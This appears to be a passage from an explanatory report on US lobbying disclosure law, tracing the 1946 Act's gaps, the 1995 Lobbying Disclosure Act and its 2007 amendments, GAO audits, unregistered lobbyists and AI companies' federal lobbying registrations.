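The auditors had agreed with the subcommittee beforehand that they would not try to identify violators, because the law was too narrow and it was too hard to establish whether anybody was "principally" engaged in lobbying. GAO could not apply the test even with ample time and staff, so a trade association's lawyer could hardly apply it with confidence, and a lawyer in doubt had good reason to advise against registering. Peter Stuart of the Christian Science Monitor reported in October 1975 that NAM had stayed off the register for 29 years on the ground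 that lobbying was not its principal purpose. It kept a permanent lobbying staff for at least part of that time.

The Supreme Court had tried to close this gap in 1954 by holding in *Harriss* that lobbying need only be one of an organisation's main purposes. The ruling helped little in practice, partly because no official explained it. The House and Senate offices that received the forms took the view that they had no authority to interpret the Act, and they issued no regulations. As late as 1991 the House Clerk's written instructions still followed interpretations from before *Harriss*, although the Clerk enclosed a copy of the judgment. Some organisations filed reports stating that, in view of *Harriss*, they did not have to file.

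### Cab fares and hidden totals

Registered lobbyists often reported almost no money. GAO grouped the reports in its sample for 1989 by lobbyist and client, which gave 368 cases. In 32% of these cases the lobbyist reported no receipts for the whole period covered, and in 58% the lobbyist reported no expenses. For 16 of the form's 22 financial categories, more than 90% of the quarterly reports showed no money. Nearly 99% showed no spending on public relations or advertising.

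Lobbyists' reports were sometimes absurdly detailed. The Act required them to list each recipient of $10 or more, and the House Judiciary Committee found that those who obeyed listed $45 phone bills, $6 cab fares and $16 messenger fees. One filer reported a $1.31 share of someone's salary. Others listed the restaurants where they had bought lunch. Yet members of Congress usually could not find out how much a firm had spent in total and for what purpose. In 1990, the newspaper Legal Times reviewed the filings of ten of the largest and best-known lobbying firms and found that they reported very low income and expenses.

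The committee gave two explanations. Some lobbyists believed that the Act did not cover their work, so they registered but left the figures blank or at zero. Others knew that it covered them but reported only the cost of meetings with members. They left out the time spent preparing for meetings, drafting amendments or talking to aides, and the salaries of the people who did this work. The first group may have been right about the law, and the second could also defend its reports, since *Harriss* had limited the whole Act to direct communication with members. Nobody could tell which omissions were unlawful without seeing a lobbyist's books.

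A register with gaps like these can mislead. Stuart compared two reports for the last quarter of 1974. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had 530 employees, reported spending $436 on lobbying, although an Internal Revenue Service audit had put lobbying at 37% of its work. Common Cause, a citizens' group campaigning for stricter lobbying laws, had 80 employees and reported $388,102. Anyone who trusted the register would have concluded that Common Cause spent nearly 900 times as much as the Chamber. Common Cause looked like the most powerful lobby in Washington because it had interpreted its reporting duty most broadly.

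Stuart also reported that registered lobbyists had disclosed $9.4 million of spending in 1973, and compared this with Senator Edmund Muskie's estimate that real spending exceeded $1 billion a year. Journalists and reformers used this ratio of about 1% to condemn the Act. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because Muskie was estimating spending that nobody had recorded.

### Clerks who could only file

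The Act required the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate to receive lobbyists' reports but gave them no power to inspect a lobbyist's records, demand a correction or impose a penalty. In 1975 the Senate assigned the work to one secretary, who described it to Stuart as "One girl, 2,000 lobbyists."

The House Clerk wrote to active registrants when a quarterly report failed to arrive, checked the forms for gaps and sent letters listing the missing items. The Senate office sent a notice only when an initial registration was incomplete. Socolar's account is more favourable to the House than the Judiciary Committee's own report, which stated that nobody reviewed registrations for accuracy or completeness. Neither office could check accuracy. But the Clerk's letters make the 94% figure for 1989 more striking, since so many lobbyists kept sending incomplete forms to an office that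 pointed out the gaps. They had no reason to do better, because neither office had a policy of referring late or incomplete filings to the Justice Department.

GAO couldn't check the figures either, because the law did not give it access to lobbyists' records. Socolar recommended random audits and a requirement that lobbyists file copies of their contracts with clients. The Justice Department's rules for foreign agents already included both. A contract would at least have shown roughly how much income a lobbyist should have reported.

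### Four prosecutions

Only the Justice Department could enforce the Act, and it almost never did. Sachs counted four prosecutions since 1946 in *Lobby Act Reform* (1975), a Congressional Research Service brief he updated until 1981. Stuart (1975) counted one test case, four prosecutions and two convictions, the second in 1956.

An early defendant named Slaughter was charged with trying to influence legislation for pay without registering. The defence argued that the Act was too vague to tell anyone what it prohibited (Schweinhaut, 1950, *United States v. Slaughter*). The case still went to trial without a jury a month later, before Alexander Holtzoff, the judge who accepted much the same argument from NAM in 1952.

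Historians of the Act usually date the end of prosecutions to *Harriss* in 1954. Abrams and Sachs wrote that the Justice Department had not begun any criminal cases since the ruling, which is consistent with a 1956 conviction only if prosecutors had brought that charge before the ruling. The retreat seems to have started earlier, since Stuart reported that the department disbanded its lobbying unit in 1953, while the *Harriss* charges were still in dispute. After the ruling, the department turned to what it called voluntary compliance, which meant telling people about the Act if it might cover them.

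From then on the department waited for complaints, and few came. Keller reported that it had investigated only five matters from 1972 to 1975. Harold Tyler, the Deputy Attorney General, said in 1975 that the department had neither the power nor the responsibility to monitor lobbying in general. Baroody (1975), in the Ford White House memorandum *Testimony of Deputy Attorney General on S. 774 and S. 815*, complained that the department's draft statement to Congress "seems designed to defend and protect" its long explanation of why it had not enforced the Act.

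The department did try once to enforce the Act. Sachs records that in 1974 it announced plans to sue three national associations, which represented cities, counties and mayors, for failing to register. The associations went to court first, arguing that the Act's exemption for public officials covered their employees because they acted for officials and were paid from public funds. The federal district court in Washington agreed. By 1983 the department was telling the Senate that the Act was "ineffective, inadequate and unenforceable".

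The Act's penalties made it easy to justify not prosecuting. No sensible prosecutor would seek a prison term and a three-year ban on lobbying for a report that was eight days late or lacked a list of employees, but the law offered no smaller penalty. Socolar suggested a civil penalty for lobbyists similar to the $200 one that federal employees already faced for filing their financial disclosures late.

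There was also disagreement over who should watch for violations. The Justice Department maintained that the House and Senate offices were in the best position to do it. Keller agreed in principle, but pointed out that the offices had no authority to review records or settle even a minor infraction. Their clerks saw violations every quarter, but only the department had the power to enforce the Act, and it did not want the work.

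### Why the reform bills of the 1970s failed

By 1975 few people defended the Act. The Justice Department called it ineffective, the National Association of Manufacturers wanted an overhaul, and the Watergate investigations had exposed secret dealings between corporations and the Nixon White House. Congress still failed to replace it, although the House passed a new lobbying bill twice and the Senate once.

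| Bill | How far it got | Grassroots lobbying | Who would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2477 (1976) | Passed the Senate, 82–9 | $5,000 a quarter on appeals to the public was enough to require registration | GAO, with the Justice Department handling court cases |
| H.R. 15 (1976) | Passed the House, 307–34 | Did not by itself require registration | GAO |
| H.R. 8494 (1978) | Passed the House, 259–140 | Registered organisations had to report it | The Attorney General, with GAO writing the rules |
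| H.R. 4395 (1979) | Left the House Judiciary Committee | Not covered | The Justice Department, with the House Clerk keeping the register |
| S. 1564 (1979) | Senate committee hearings | Registered organisations had to report it | The Attorney General, with civil penalties only |

The best chance to reform the law came in 1976, and the effort seems to have failed mainly for lack of time. The Senate passed its bill in June. In the House, two committees shared jurisdiction and produced competing versions. The House chose between them only in the early hours of 29 September, after 14 hours of debate, when Congress was about to adjourn. The Senate needed unanimous consent to take up the House bill and did not get it. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the responsible committee, called the bill "apparently dead for this year".

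When members tried again, the House majority shrank and the votes against rose from 34 to 140. By then the disagreements were clearer, and the hardest was over grassroots lobbying.

Companies' campaigns showed why disclosure law should cover appeals to the public to write to Congress. In 1975 the chairman of General Motors wrote to all 1.3 million stockholders and asked them to press Congress to delay stricter limits on car emissions. Under *Harriss*, the company did not have to report the cost of the letters because it was spending its own money. GAO (1977) warned the House Judiciary Committee that the successor to H.R. 15 would leave much of this gap open, because an organisation that only urged the public to write to Congress would never have to register. It recommended a separate spending threshold for such campaigns.

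Opponents thought such a threshold would reach far beyond lobbyists. One witness told the Senate in 1983 that regulating indirect efforts would cover "virtually all activity designed to promote a given public policy viewpoint". Smaller groups feared the record-keeping, and the bills' critics argued that the burden would discourage such groups from speaking at all. Jerome Waldie, a former congressman who had served on California's new lobbying commission and then become a lobbyist, supported reform but said California's strict law threatened to drive out everyone except the big lobbies.

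The Supreme Court had protected the membership lists of civil rights groups from disclosure, and Alan Coffey, who worked for the House Judiciary Committee, warned Republican members that a requirement to name donors who gave more than $100 might be struck down for the same reason. The Chamber of Commerce, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader all opposed the 1975 proposals as too restrictive.

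Congress could not agree on whether to require reporting of grassroots lobbying. In 1978 the House Judiciary Committee removed the requirement from H.R. 8494, and the full House put it back. The Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee then deleted it from its own bill and never finished work on the rest. The House also adopted an amendment requiring each registered organisation to identify its chief executive, paid or unpaid, and the issues on which he lobbied. The present law has no such requirement.

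Members disagreed just as much about who should enforce a new law. The first bills of 1975 would have given enforcement to the Federal Election Commission, which Congress had just created. Coffey objected that Congress appointed most of the commissioners, while prosecution belonged to the executive. The 1976 bills would have given the job to GAO instead. In 1978 the Judiciary Committee transferred nearly all of GAO's enforcement powers to the Attorney General and left GAO to handle the paperwork.

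GAO objected to running the register without enforcement powers. In *An Evaluation of H. R. 1180* (1977), it asked for civil enforcement powers, arguing that these would avoid conflict with the Attorney General. Two years later Keller told the House subcommittee that under its latest bill GAO could not even ask an organisation informally whether it had forgotten to send a report, because such questions would go to the Attorney General. GAO would appear responsible for a register that it could not keep in order. He urged the subcommittee either to add the powers or to give the register to somebody else. The Judiciary Committee chose the second option, and H.R. 4395 put the Clerk of the House in charge of the register and the Justice Department in charge of enforcement. This was essentially the arrangement that had failed since 1946.

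Other disputes concerned the definition of a lobbyist. H.R. 15 and its successor would have required an organisation to register if one employee spent 20% of his time on lobbying. GAO observed that a company could employ 20 people who each spent 19% of their time on it and never register. The successor bill also exempted any communication made at the request of a federal officer, so a congressman could ask a company to lobby his colleagues and none of that lobbying would count. Congress still included a 20% test in the 1995 law.

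Abrams and Sachs thought the underlying obstacle to reform was the lack of an accepted definition of a lobbyist. That was certainly part of the problem, but in 1976 the two chambers passed bills with different definitions by huge margins, so most members would evidently accept an imperfect one. The pattern of amendments suggests that disputes over grassroots lobbying and donors' names did more to block reform later, as did the fact that the existing law suited organisations that reported $436 a quarter under it. The main reform effort lapsed after 1979, and the 1946 Act remained in force until 1995.

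### Where the 1946 Act leaked

The following list starts with gaps that people could use lawfully and ends with weaknesses that let them break the law safely.

1. Main purpose. An organisation could decide that lobbying was not one of its main purposes and stay off the register, and no official would contradict it.
2. Own money. A company that lobbied out of its revenue and collected no contributions did not have to report what it spent.
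3. Staff contacts. On the usual reading of *Harriss*, a lobbyist who dealt only with congressional aides did not have to register.
4. Executive branch. The Act did not cover attempts to influence the White House, government departments or regulators.
5. Grassroots campaigns. Most people believed that the Act did not apply to paying for letters, advertisements or other appeals to the public, and nobody enforced it as if it did.
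6. Hidden totals. Lobbyists itemised taxi fares and could leave out salaries, research and preparation, so that readers could not see what a campaign cost.
7. Stale reports. The public often saw the information months after Congress had voted.
8. Unclear rules. The form was ambiguous, and neither the House nor the Senate office would say what the Act meant.
9. Missing filers. Nobody had the task of looking for people who should have registered and had not.
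10. Unchecked reports. Nobody could routinely compare a report with the lobbyist's accounts or contracts, and the clerks could not compel anyone to correct it.
11. Crime or nothing. The only penalties were criminal, so prosecutors ignored ordinary violations.

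## The Lobbying Disclosure Act: what it fixed and what it left open

Congress replaced the 1946 Act with the Lobbying Disclosure Act in December 1995, and hardly any member opposed it. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 30 votes to none, and President Clinton signed it on 19 December. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, Clinton raised the old question at the signing of how to control special interests' access to government while respecting citizens' rights. The drafters had addressed it by covering far more people than the 1946 Act did and requiring less detail from each.

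The table sets today's LDA, with its later amendments, against the eleven leaks in the 1946 Act.

| Leak in the 1946 Act | The LDA today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Tests based on contacts and working time | Smaller gap, in a new place |
| Own money | Spending counts, wherever the money came from | Closed |
| Staff contacts | Congressional staff are covered officials | Closed |
| Executive branch | The White House, agency heads, political appointees and senior officers are covered | Mostly closed |
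| Grassroots campaigns | Outside the definition of lobbying | Open |
| Hidden totals | One total a quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | Closed, but with no breakdown |
| Stale reports | Due 20 days after each quarter, then online | Closed in 2007 |
| Unclear rules | Published guidance with worked examples | Mostly closed |
| Missing filers | Nobody has the task of finding them | Open |
| Unchecked reports | Congressional offices review forms; GAO samples them | Partly closed |
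| Crime or nothing | Civil fines of up to $200,000 as well as criminal penalties | Closed on paper |

### Hours instead of purpose

Whether lobbying was somebody's "principal purpose" was open to dispute, so the LDA replaced that test with thresholds an employer can measure. A paid advocate is now a lobbyist after more than one lobbying contact for a client, if lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time the person works for that client over any three-month period. Calls to two officials about the same bill on the same day count as two contacts.

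Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. The threshold is $16,000 a quarter in lobbying expenses for an organisation with its own lobbyists and $3,500 a quarter from each client for a lobbying firm, up from $14,000 and $3,000 before January 2025. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), these thresholds matter only to organisations that lobby very little, and the tests about the individual usually determine whether registration is required.

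The 20% test measures the share of time spent lobbying, not the amount, so someone who lobbies more may not count as a lobbyist. Suppose an outside lawyer works ten hours in a quarter for an AI company and spends three of them on a bill, including two calls to Senate staff. She is a lobbyist for that client because she spent 30% of her time for it on lobbying. The company's own head of policy works about 500 hours in the same quarter and spends 75 of them lobbying. He lobbied for 25 times as many hours as she did, but he is not a lobbyist because they were only 15% of his time.

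The test also depends on the employer's own calculation. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, the LDA contains no special record-keeping rules, and a registrant needs only a reasonable system that it follows in good faith. A company that decides its head of policy spends 15% of his time on lobbying does not have to show how it reached that figure. The LDA therefore shifted the room for argument from an organisation's purpose to how its employees spend their time, which may not be recorded.

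The definition of a lobbying contact has nineteen exceptions. Some cover communications that already leave a public record, such as testimony to a committee or written comments filed in a public proceeding, so an AI developer's formal comments on a proposed regulation are not a lobbying contact but anyone can read them. Others protect particular speakers, such as journalists, churches and whistleblowers, or leave out routine requests for a meeting. One exception is harder to defend. If a covered official asks for specific information, a written reply to that official is not a lobbying contact either. A Senate aide can ask an AI company how a clause would affect its business, and the company can send a memorandum that no public file will contain. (Time spent on the reply may still count as lobbying activity if it supports other contacts.)

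The Act also covers less of the executive branch than the House Judiciary Committee described. The committee's report listed the Senior Executive Service, the senior managers just below the political appointees, among the covered officials. Under the current guidance, these managers are not covered unless they fall into another category. This probably matters more for AI than for many subjects, since agencies settle much of the detail of testing, procurement and export licensing below the level of political appointees.

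### What Congress stopped asking for

The LDA ended the requirement to itemise cab fares, but it also dropped two more useful disclosures. Lobbyists had to state on the 1946 form whether they were for or against each bill, and organisations had to name everyone who contributed $500 or more. An LDA report must describe the specific issue, and the Secretary and Clerk tell filers that a bill number alone is not enough, but a company can comply fully without revealing whether it wanted the bill to pass.

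Congress had a more demanding model in the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which made lobbyists for foreign clients list every federal official they met, unless an exemption applied, and let the Justice Department inspect their books. The 1995 law moved lobbyists for foreign companies from that system to the LDA, which requires them to name only the agencies and chambers they contacted. A lobbyist for a foreign AI developer may therefore disclose less about meetings today than the law required in 1994, if the work serves the company's commercial interests and not those of a government.

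The committee had some reason to doubt that more detail meant more disclosure. It cited a GAO study that found half of registered foreign agents did not fully disclose their activities and more than half missed their deadlines. It also worried about discouraging registration, because a single registrable act exposed everything a foreign agent did for the client, while those who never registered faced no inspection. A simpler form may well have led more people to register. Congress could still have kept one extra line for the filer's position on each bill, which would have taken almost no time to fill in.

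### Grassroots lobbying, dropped twice

Congress left grassroots lobbying out of the LDA because such lobbying had just helped to defeat a bill that would have covered it. In 1994 House and Senate negotiators agreed on a bill that would have required registered lobbyists to disclose paid efforts to generate letters and calls from the public. The House approved it in late September. Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking House Republican, and the Christian Coalition, a conservative religious organisation, argued that the grassroots provisions would burden religious and citizens' groups that urged their supporters to write to Congress. Opponents filibustered the bill in the Senate, and in October its sponsors twice failed to get the 60 votes needed to end debate.

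The bill covered paid organisers, not the people who wrote the letters, so an ordinary churchgoer would have had nothing to report. Groups that employed lobbyists and also mobilised large memberships had a stronger objection, since they would have had to track and publish another kind of spending. The issue's effect on the outcome is uncertain because the same bill would have banned most gifts from lobbyists to members of Congress, and a senator who disliked the gift ban could cite freedom of speech as the reason for opposing the bill.

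When the sponsors tried again in 1995, they left out grassroots lobbying and dealt with gifts separately. The LDA passed by lopsided votes in large part because of those omissions.

Grassroots lobbying disclosure failed again in 2007, after the corruption scandal around the lobbyist Jack Abramoff had revived support for reform. The Senate's ethics bill at first required firms to register if they received $25,000 or more in a quarter to stimulate grassroots lobbying. It exempted campaigns aimed at fewer than 500 people and an organisation's messages to its own members. These exemptions answered part of the 1994 complaint, but groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Right to Life Committee still objected. In January the Senate voted 55 to 43 for an amendment by Senator Robert Bennett of Utah that removed the provision, and the final law did not restore it.

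In an example from the official guidance, a company that wants a road bypass draws up a lobbying plan. It hires one firm to help write the plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of producing the plan but not the cost of the advertising. Similarly, an AI developer fighting a safety bill would have to report the cost of its strategy memo but not of its television campaign, however much more the campaign cost.

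### How many more people registered

Registrations rose at once. GAO's *Lobbyists' Registrations* (1996), a count made before the first year was over, found that registered organisations had increased from 1,299 to 2,778 and individual lobbyists from 4,779 to 9,976. GAO's *Government Operations* (1998) found that the total for all of 1996 was almost two and a half times the figure under the old law. It counted 10,612 organisations and individuals registered only under the LDA, and 1,863 registered only under the 1946 Act.

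The two counts are consistent. If the old register listed about 6,100 organisations and individuals, removing 1,863 and adding 10,612 gives about 14,800, or 2.4 times as many.

Most of the new registrants had probably been obeying the old law. The LDA extended registration to people who lobbied congressional aides or executive officials, and it abolished the "principal purpose" test that had kept large organisations off the register. The increase is good evidence that the wider definitions worked. It is much weaker evidence about compliance, because GAO compared the two registers with each other and not with a list of everyone who should have registered.

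The 1,863 who disappeared are harder to explain. Some had presumably retired or changed jobs. Others may have registered under the old Act out of caution, then stopped because they fell below the new thresholds.

### The 2007 amendments

The LDA at first lengthened the delay before lobbying was disclosed. The 1946 Act had required quarterly reports, but the new law required them only twice a year, with 45 days to file after each six-month period. A meeting on 2 January could go undisclosed until mid-August. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 14 September 2007, restored quarterly reporting and tightened several other provisions.

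| | LDA as passed in 1995 | LDA today |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on lobbying | Twice a year, within 45 days | Quarterly, within 20 days |
| Period for the 20% test | Six months | Three months |
| Threshold for an organisation with its own lobbyists | $20,000 in six months | $16,000 in a quarter |
| Threshold for a lobbying firm, per client | $5,000 in six months | $3,500 in a quarter |
| Rounding of totals | Nearest $20,000 | Nearest $10,000 |
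| Lobbyists' past government jobs | Previous two years | Previous 20 years |
| Political contributions | No report | Report twice a year |
| Maximum civil fine | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to five years in prison for knowing and corrupt violations |
| Outside audit | None | GAO, every year |

The shorter period for the 20% test covers more people who lobby in bursts. An employee might spend 25% of her time on an AI bill while a committee considers it and 5% in the following quarter. Her six-month average would be 15%, so she could have stayed off the register under the 1995 rule. Under the current rule, the first quarter alone makes her a lobbyist.

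Every registrant and every individual lobbyist it names must file the contribution report, form LD-203, even if they have given nothing. The report lists contributions of $200 or more to federal candidates, political party committees and leadership PACs, which politicians use to support one another. Super PACs are not on the list of recipients. The report also covers payments for events that honour officials and for presidential libraries and inaugurations. Filers certify that they know the congressional gift rules and have not knowingly broken them.

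Congress also made it easier to identify who is behind a coalition. The 1995 Act required a registrant to name an outside backer only if the backer gave more than $10,000 in six months and planned or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The committee wanted to stop the real parties from hiding behind temporary coalitions. But it said that forcing established organisations to name their members would be unconstitutional under *NAACP v. Alabama*, the 1958 case that protected a civil rights group's membership list. Since 2007 registrants have had to name, with some exceptions, any backer that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter and "actively participates".

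Whether a coalition or association must disclose a member organisation depends heavily on its committee structure. In one of the guidance's examples, ten organisations each put $50,000 into a coalition, and a vice president of one of them sits in the informal group that directs its strategy. The coalition must disclose that organisation. In another, an association has 1,000 members who each pay $20,000 towards lobbying, and one member has a seat on the board. The board approves the overall lobbying budget and leaves the rest to a separate committee, so the association need not disclose the board member's employer. An AI developer that wants to avoid disclosure would therefore do better with a seat on such a board than on the lobbying committee.

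### Four employees and one name

Because the LDA has one test for naming people and another for counting money, a report can give an accurate spending total and still omit most of the people whose work it covers. Suppose four people at an AI developer work on a federal AI bill during one quarter. Ruth is a full-time lobbyist. Owen, who runs the policy department, spends 15% of his time on lobbying and holds ten meetings with Senate staff. Karen, the chief executive, spends 3% of her time on lobbying and meets four senators in Washington. Paul, a former congressman with the title "strategic adviser", spends half his time deciding whom the others should see and what they should argue, but he never contacts an official himself.

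| | Lobbying contacts | Share of time | Named as a lobbyist? | Cost in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, lobbyist | Dozens | 100% | Yes | $90,000 |
| Owen, head of policy | 10 | 15% | No | $18,000 (15% of $120,000) |
| Karen, chief executive | 4 | 3% | No | $20,000 (3% of $500,000, plus $5,000 in travel) |
| Paul, strategic adviser | None | 50% | No | $75,000 (half of $150,000) |

Owen and Karen fail the time test, and Paul fails the contact test. But once the company is a registrant, it must report all its lobbying expenses, including the time of employees who are not lobbyists. In an example much like Karen's in the guidance, the head of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss a contract, and the company must report a share of his salary and his plane ticket even though it does not list his name. Paul's time also counts because planning in support of contacts is a lobbying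 activity.

The total comes to $203,000, which the company reports as $200,000 with only Ruth's name beside it. More than half of the money paid for people the report does not mention, though a reader might assume it all paid for Ruth. The reader would also not learn that the chief executive met four senators or that Paul, a former congressman, planned the campaign. The company would have to disclose Paul's years in Congress if he were a registered lobbyist.

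If Ruth left and the other three carried on as before, the company would no longer employ anybody who met the definition of a lobbyist. It could then end its registration, and the remaining $113,000 a quarter would go undisclosed. In 1977, GAO had warned Congress about this weakness of a 20% test. Few large companies would rearrange their staff just to avoid a form, and many employ lobbyists openly. The rule has more effect on smaller companies and on individuals who can choose how to describe their work.

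### Totals that do not compare

Adding up reported totals can count the same money twice. An organisation that employs lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its own total, and each firm reports the same fee as income. If the invented company also paid a firm $60,000, the company would report about $260,000 and the firm would report another $60,000. Adding the two figures would count the fee twice. Trade association dues cause the same problem, because a member must include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying and the association also reports its own spending.

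A larger difficulty is that some organisations may choose which definition of lobbying they report under. Those that already calculate lobbying costs for tax purposes can use the tax definitions instead of the LDA's. On the quarterly report, Method A uses the LDA definition, Method B uses a tax definition for charities, and Method C uses one for businesses and trade associations. An organisation must use the same method for a whole calendar year.

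The tax definitions include lobbying of state governments and grassroots lobbying, which the LDA leaves out, but they count contacts with fewer executive branch officials. Suppose an AI developer spends $2 million lobbying Congress, $1 million lobbying federal officials whom only the LDA covers, $1 million lobbying state legislatures and $3 million on advertisements asking voters to oppose a bill. Under Method A it reports $3 million. Under Method C it reports $6 million, and the filing does not show how much of that went to advertising. The Secretary and Clerk forbid Method C filers to subtract the state and grassroots portions.

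So a company can appear to have doubled its lobbying by switching reporting methods, and comparing two companies that use different methods may mean very little. Method C also brings some grassroots spending into the federal register, which the LDA does not require, but only as part of a larger total from which it can't be separated.

In 1999 GAO found that most organisations with the choice used the LDA definition, and that those using the business tax definition reported the highest average spending. It also found that the choice could affect whether an organisation registered at all, because the chosen definition determines which expenses count towards the threshold. GAO concluded that the tax option could conflict with the law's purpose of public disclosure. It suggested that Congress could abolish the option, or keep the tax definitions but require organisations to report only the federal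 portion. GAO recorded that by June 2005 Congress had neither considered nor acted on the suggestion. Organisations can still choose the tax option.

### What GAO checks

The 1995 law told the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House to review filings and ask for corrections, which their predecessors had no clear authority to do. It expressly withheld the power to audit or investigate, so they can notice a blank box or a missing report but cannot ask to see a company's accounts. The 2007 amendments directed GAO to examine a sample of reports every year, beginning with *Lobbying Disclosure* (2008).

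GAO's nineteenth audit, published on 30 June 2026, covered reports from the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Auditors drew a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports, interviewed the people responsible for them and asked for supporting documents. Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94% of reports. In about 2% of those cases, the documents differed from the report by $10,000 or more.

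Documents supported the other details somewhat less often. Lobbyists produced documents for every listed individual in 80% of reports. Documents confirmed reported lobbying of the Senate in 84% of cases, the House in 82% and federal agencies in 81%. The law does not require lobbyists to keep such documents, so a missing one does not prove that a report is false. GAO also compared 160 contribution reports with campaign finance records and estimated that 7% of all such reports left out at least one contribution.

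This is a great improvement on the 1946 Act, under which audits found most reports late or incomplete. Of the 95 lobbyists who answered GAO's question about the form, 85 said it was very easy or somewhat easy to comply. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them, which suggests that the audit leads to some corrections. But the sample is so small that a typical report has roughly a one in 700 chance of being picked in a given year. The 2026 sample included the software company C3.AI and the chip maker Intel, but no report by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

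The audit also covers less than the 94% figure may suggest. The statute does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered but did not, or to determine whether registrants reported all their lobbying, and GAO states that both questions were outside its scope. An auditor could confirm every figure in the invented company's report but would have no reason to examine a company that had arranged its staff so that nobody reached 20%.

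### Referrals without cases

Enforcement also focuses on registrants, so it can miss lobbyists who never register. When a registrant fails to file a report or correct a mistake, the Secretary of the Senate or the Clerk of the House writes to it. If it does not respond properly within 60 days, they refer it to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, whose staff contact it by email, letter or phone. If another 60 days pass without an answer, the office decides whether to bring a case.

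By December 2025, the office had received 12,391 referrals for the years 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had filed the missing report in about 46% of them. Many of the rest are less serious than they seem, because a large number of pending referrals, according to officials who spoke to GAO, concern individual contribution reports by lobbyists who have left the firm in question. The officials also said they classify about a tenth of referrals as involving people they cannot locate. The office began sending automatic emails in 2025 and says lobbyists answer them faster than letters.

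The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reported no civil or criminal enforcement action against any lobbyist in 2025. Its officials said they had adequate powers and resources, with one full-time coordinator, three part-time paralegals and prosecutors as needed. The full-time investigator retired in 2025, and the office planned to hire a replacement in 2026. A lobbyist becomes a "chronic offender", and so gets an investigator's attention, only if they have more than ten referrals and the office has an allegation that they are still lobbying.

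The penalties may be useful despite the lack of cases. Most people who receive a letter from a federal prosecutor probably file the form, and a $200,000 fine is a more believable threat than the prison terms in the 1946 Act. But the process starts when an expected report doesn't arrive. A company that has never registered has no report due, so no clerk notices a gap and no referral follows. The committee said in 1995 that refusing to register breaks the law just as failing to file a quarterly report does, but a refusal would come to light only if someone complained or a prosecutor came across it by accident.

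### Lobbyists who never register

Researchers have tried to estimate how much lobbying the register misses. Like GAO in 1991, the political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas began with a commercial directory of Washington representatives, in their case Lobbyists.info. They went further than GAO by drawing a random sample from the directory and having student assistants look up each person's current and past jobs online, as LaPira explained in the Sunlight Foundation's *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (2013).

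*Shadow Lobbyists*, a set of slides, reports on a sample of 367 people from the directory, which had 31,967 entries in 2012. About a fifth worked on elections and a few were federal employees, which left 285 in policy advocacy. Of these, 47.7% were active registered lobbyists that year, 18.2% had registered but were inactive, and 34.0% were unregistered, so just over half were not reporting any lobbying. Scaled up to the whole directory, that is about 13,000 people, compared with roughly 11,800 active registered lobbyists. Sampling error alone could move the share who did not report by about six percentage points either way.

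LaPira and Thomas counted everyone whose paid work was to influence public policy, whether or not the person met the LDA's definition, so their figure is not an estimate of how many people broke the law. A biography gives a job title but not the number of calls to officials or the percentage of time spent on them. In the invented company, Owen and Paul would both count as unregistered, though both would be within the law. The count could also be too high or too low, because the directory includes some people who rarely lobby and probably misses executives like Karen and advisers who prefer not to advertise.

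An employer may take a lobbyist off its list if the person spends less than 20% of their time lobbying and the employer expects this to continue through the next quarter, or if the person does not expect to make more lobbying contacts. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics, studied people who were registered in 2011 and went inactive in 2012. It found that nearly half were still with the same employer and that many continued to influence policy, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013). The Center attributed much of the apparent decline in lobbying at the time to people using this rule.

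Some of them had good reasons to leave the register. Since 2007 a registered lobbyist has had to file personal contribution reports and certify compliance with the gift rules, and from 2009 President Obama's ethics rules kept recent lobbyists out of some government jobs. A person near the 20% threshold could avoid these rules by lobbying slightly less or by counting the hours differently, and nobody outside the firm could tell which had happened.

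Later research looked at revenue instead of job titles. *Unregistered lobbyists, including former members of Congress, are a key resource* examined lobbying firms that hired former members and staff of Congress who did not register as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when these people joined, about as much as when a firm gained a registered lobbyist of average ability. The researchers found this hard to reconcile with the 20% threshold, because recruits who spent less than a fifth of their time on lobbying would have brought in about as much revenue as colleagues who did far more of it.

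One possible explanation is that they lobbied more than they admitted. Another is that a famous name attracts clients, whom registered colleagues then serve, which would be legal. *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's account of the same study for general readers, acknowledges that the researchers cannot see exactly what these recruits do. It opens with two well-known cases, former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle and Newt Gingrich, who had fought the 1994 bill. Gingrich later received $1.6 million from the mortgage company Freddie Mac as a consultant and never registered as a lobbyist.

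The gap may be even wider for lobbying on regulations. *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, a study of financial rule-making, estimated that unregistered advocates working on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, plausibly outnumbered registered lobbyists by more than half. Many were probably lawyers who dealt with career staff or filed comments on the record, neither of which the LDA counts as a lobbying contact. If Congress passes a broad AI law and leaves agencies to write the rules, advocates like these will probably do much of the arguing over what the law means.

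## What AI companies report to Congress

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all register and file quarterly reports under the LDA, though some of their advocates are not listed on the forms. The chip maker Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, also file. Four years ago Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). OpenAI's own registration took effect in October 2023, and Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024.

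### Quarterly totals, 2024 to 2026

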